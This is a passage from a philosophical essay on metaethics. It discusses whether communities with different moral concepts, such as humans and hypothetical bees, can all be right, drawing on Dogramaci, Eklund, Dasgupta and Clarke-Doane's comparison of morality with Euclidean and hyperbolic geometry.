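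Dogramaci denies that there is any further question to answer. If someone asks which moral concepts are the right ones to use, the word "right" already has a meaning that determines the answer, just as it does when someone asks about the right way to treat a pig. We can only gesture at some deeper sense of "right", and he takes this as a sign that there isn't one. Eklund calls this reaction complacent, and Dogramaci accepts the label. He doesn't mind if people feel lucky to have their concepts, because this kind of luck doesn't make any of their beliefs less likely to be true.

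If the human and the bee have different concepts, the bee's existence is no evidence against the human's moral beliefs. Similarly, an English speaker who learns that he could easily have grown up speaking Finnish has no reason to doubt what he says in English. His situation is unlike that of someone who learns that he holds one of 100 equally likely lottery tickets and should therefore expect to lose.

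Eklund considers the thesis that a word's practical role determines its reference, which would remove the luck. No two communities could then use rival concepts in the same role, so nobody could have ended up with the wrong one. But all 100 species would then be talking about the same property whenever their moral words had the same role, so their codes would be incompatible again. Without evidence favoring one code over the others, each would have at most a 1 percent chance of being right. A realist who uses this thesis to rule out luck in concepts must therefore accept the risk of luck in beliefs.

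Dasgupta also has a paper on the metaethics of AI, about how our concepts extend to very unfamiliar minds. The same question arises for the bee. Humans have mostly used "wrong" to condemn other humans, so their past usage may fit both a property that covers what bees do and one that doesn't. Under conceptual diversity, the human can condemn the bee's killing only if his word "wrong" refers to the property that covers it. Truth-Max might have to be combined with naturalness to settle which property the word refers to, since a property that applies to any agent seems less arbitrary than one limited to a single species.

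### When every concept has its truths

Justin Clarke-Doane thinks an important question remains even if every community is right in its own terms. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), he compares morality with geometry. Through a point not on a given line, Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to that line, while hyperbolic geometry allows more than one. As pure mathematics, each claim is true of its own kind of space. Two mathematicians who understand both geometries have nothing to argue about unless they want to know which one describes physical space.

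If moral truths are like this, it is easy to explain how the human and the bee can both be reliable, because each has a concept with its own truths. But Clarke-Doane points out that somebody who knows all these truths still has to decide what to do. A woman who knows that killing a brother is wrong in the human's sense and a duty in the bee's must choose which truths to consult, as the visitor to Moral Twin Earth did. Learning about more moral concepts would give her more facts of the same kind, but she would still have to choose. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are not questions about what the facts are.

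Clarke-Doane and Dogramaci may agree that no fact singles out the right moral concept. Dogramaci infers that there is nothing to worry about, while Clarke-Doane infers that moral realism, even if true, doesn't settle what people most wanted morality to settle. One could object that asking what to do is just asking what one *ought* to do, and that "ought" has a content like any other word. But the woman could know what she ought to do in both senses and still be undecided, so neither piece of knowledge is the same as deciding.

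The human may never face her question, because his concept of wrongness already guides what he does. Once he judges that killing a brother is wrong, he drops the idea, and learning that bees have another concept gives him no reason to reconsider. The question is more pressing for a child who grows up in the valley with human and bee neighbours, learns both moral vocabularies equally well and feels guilt in both. When her hive runs short of food, she can truly say both that it would be wrong to kill her brother and that it would be her "duty". A debunker can't show that either belief is false, and a realist of Dogramaci's kind can't tell her which one to act on without using one of the two vocabularies.
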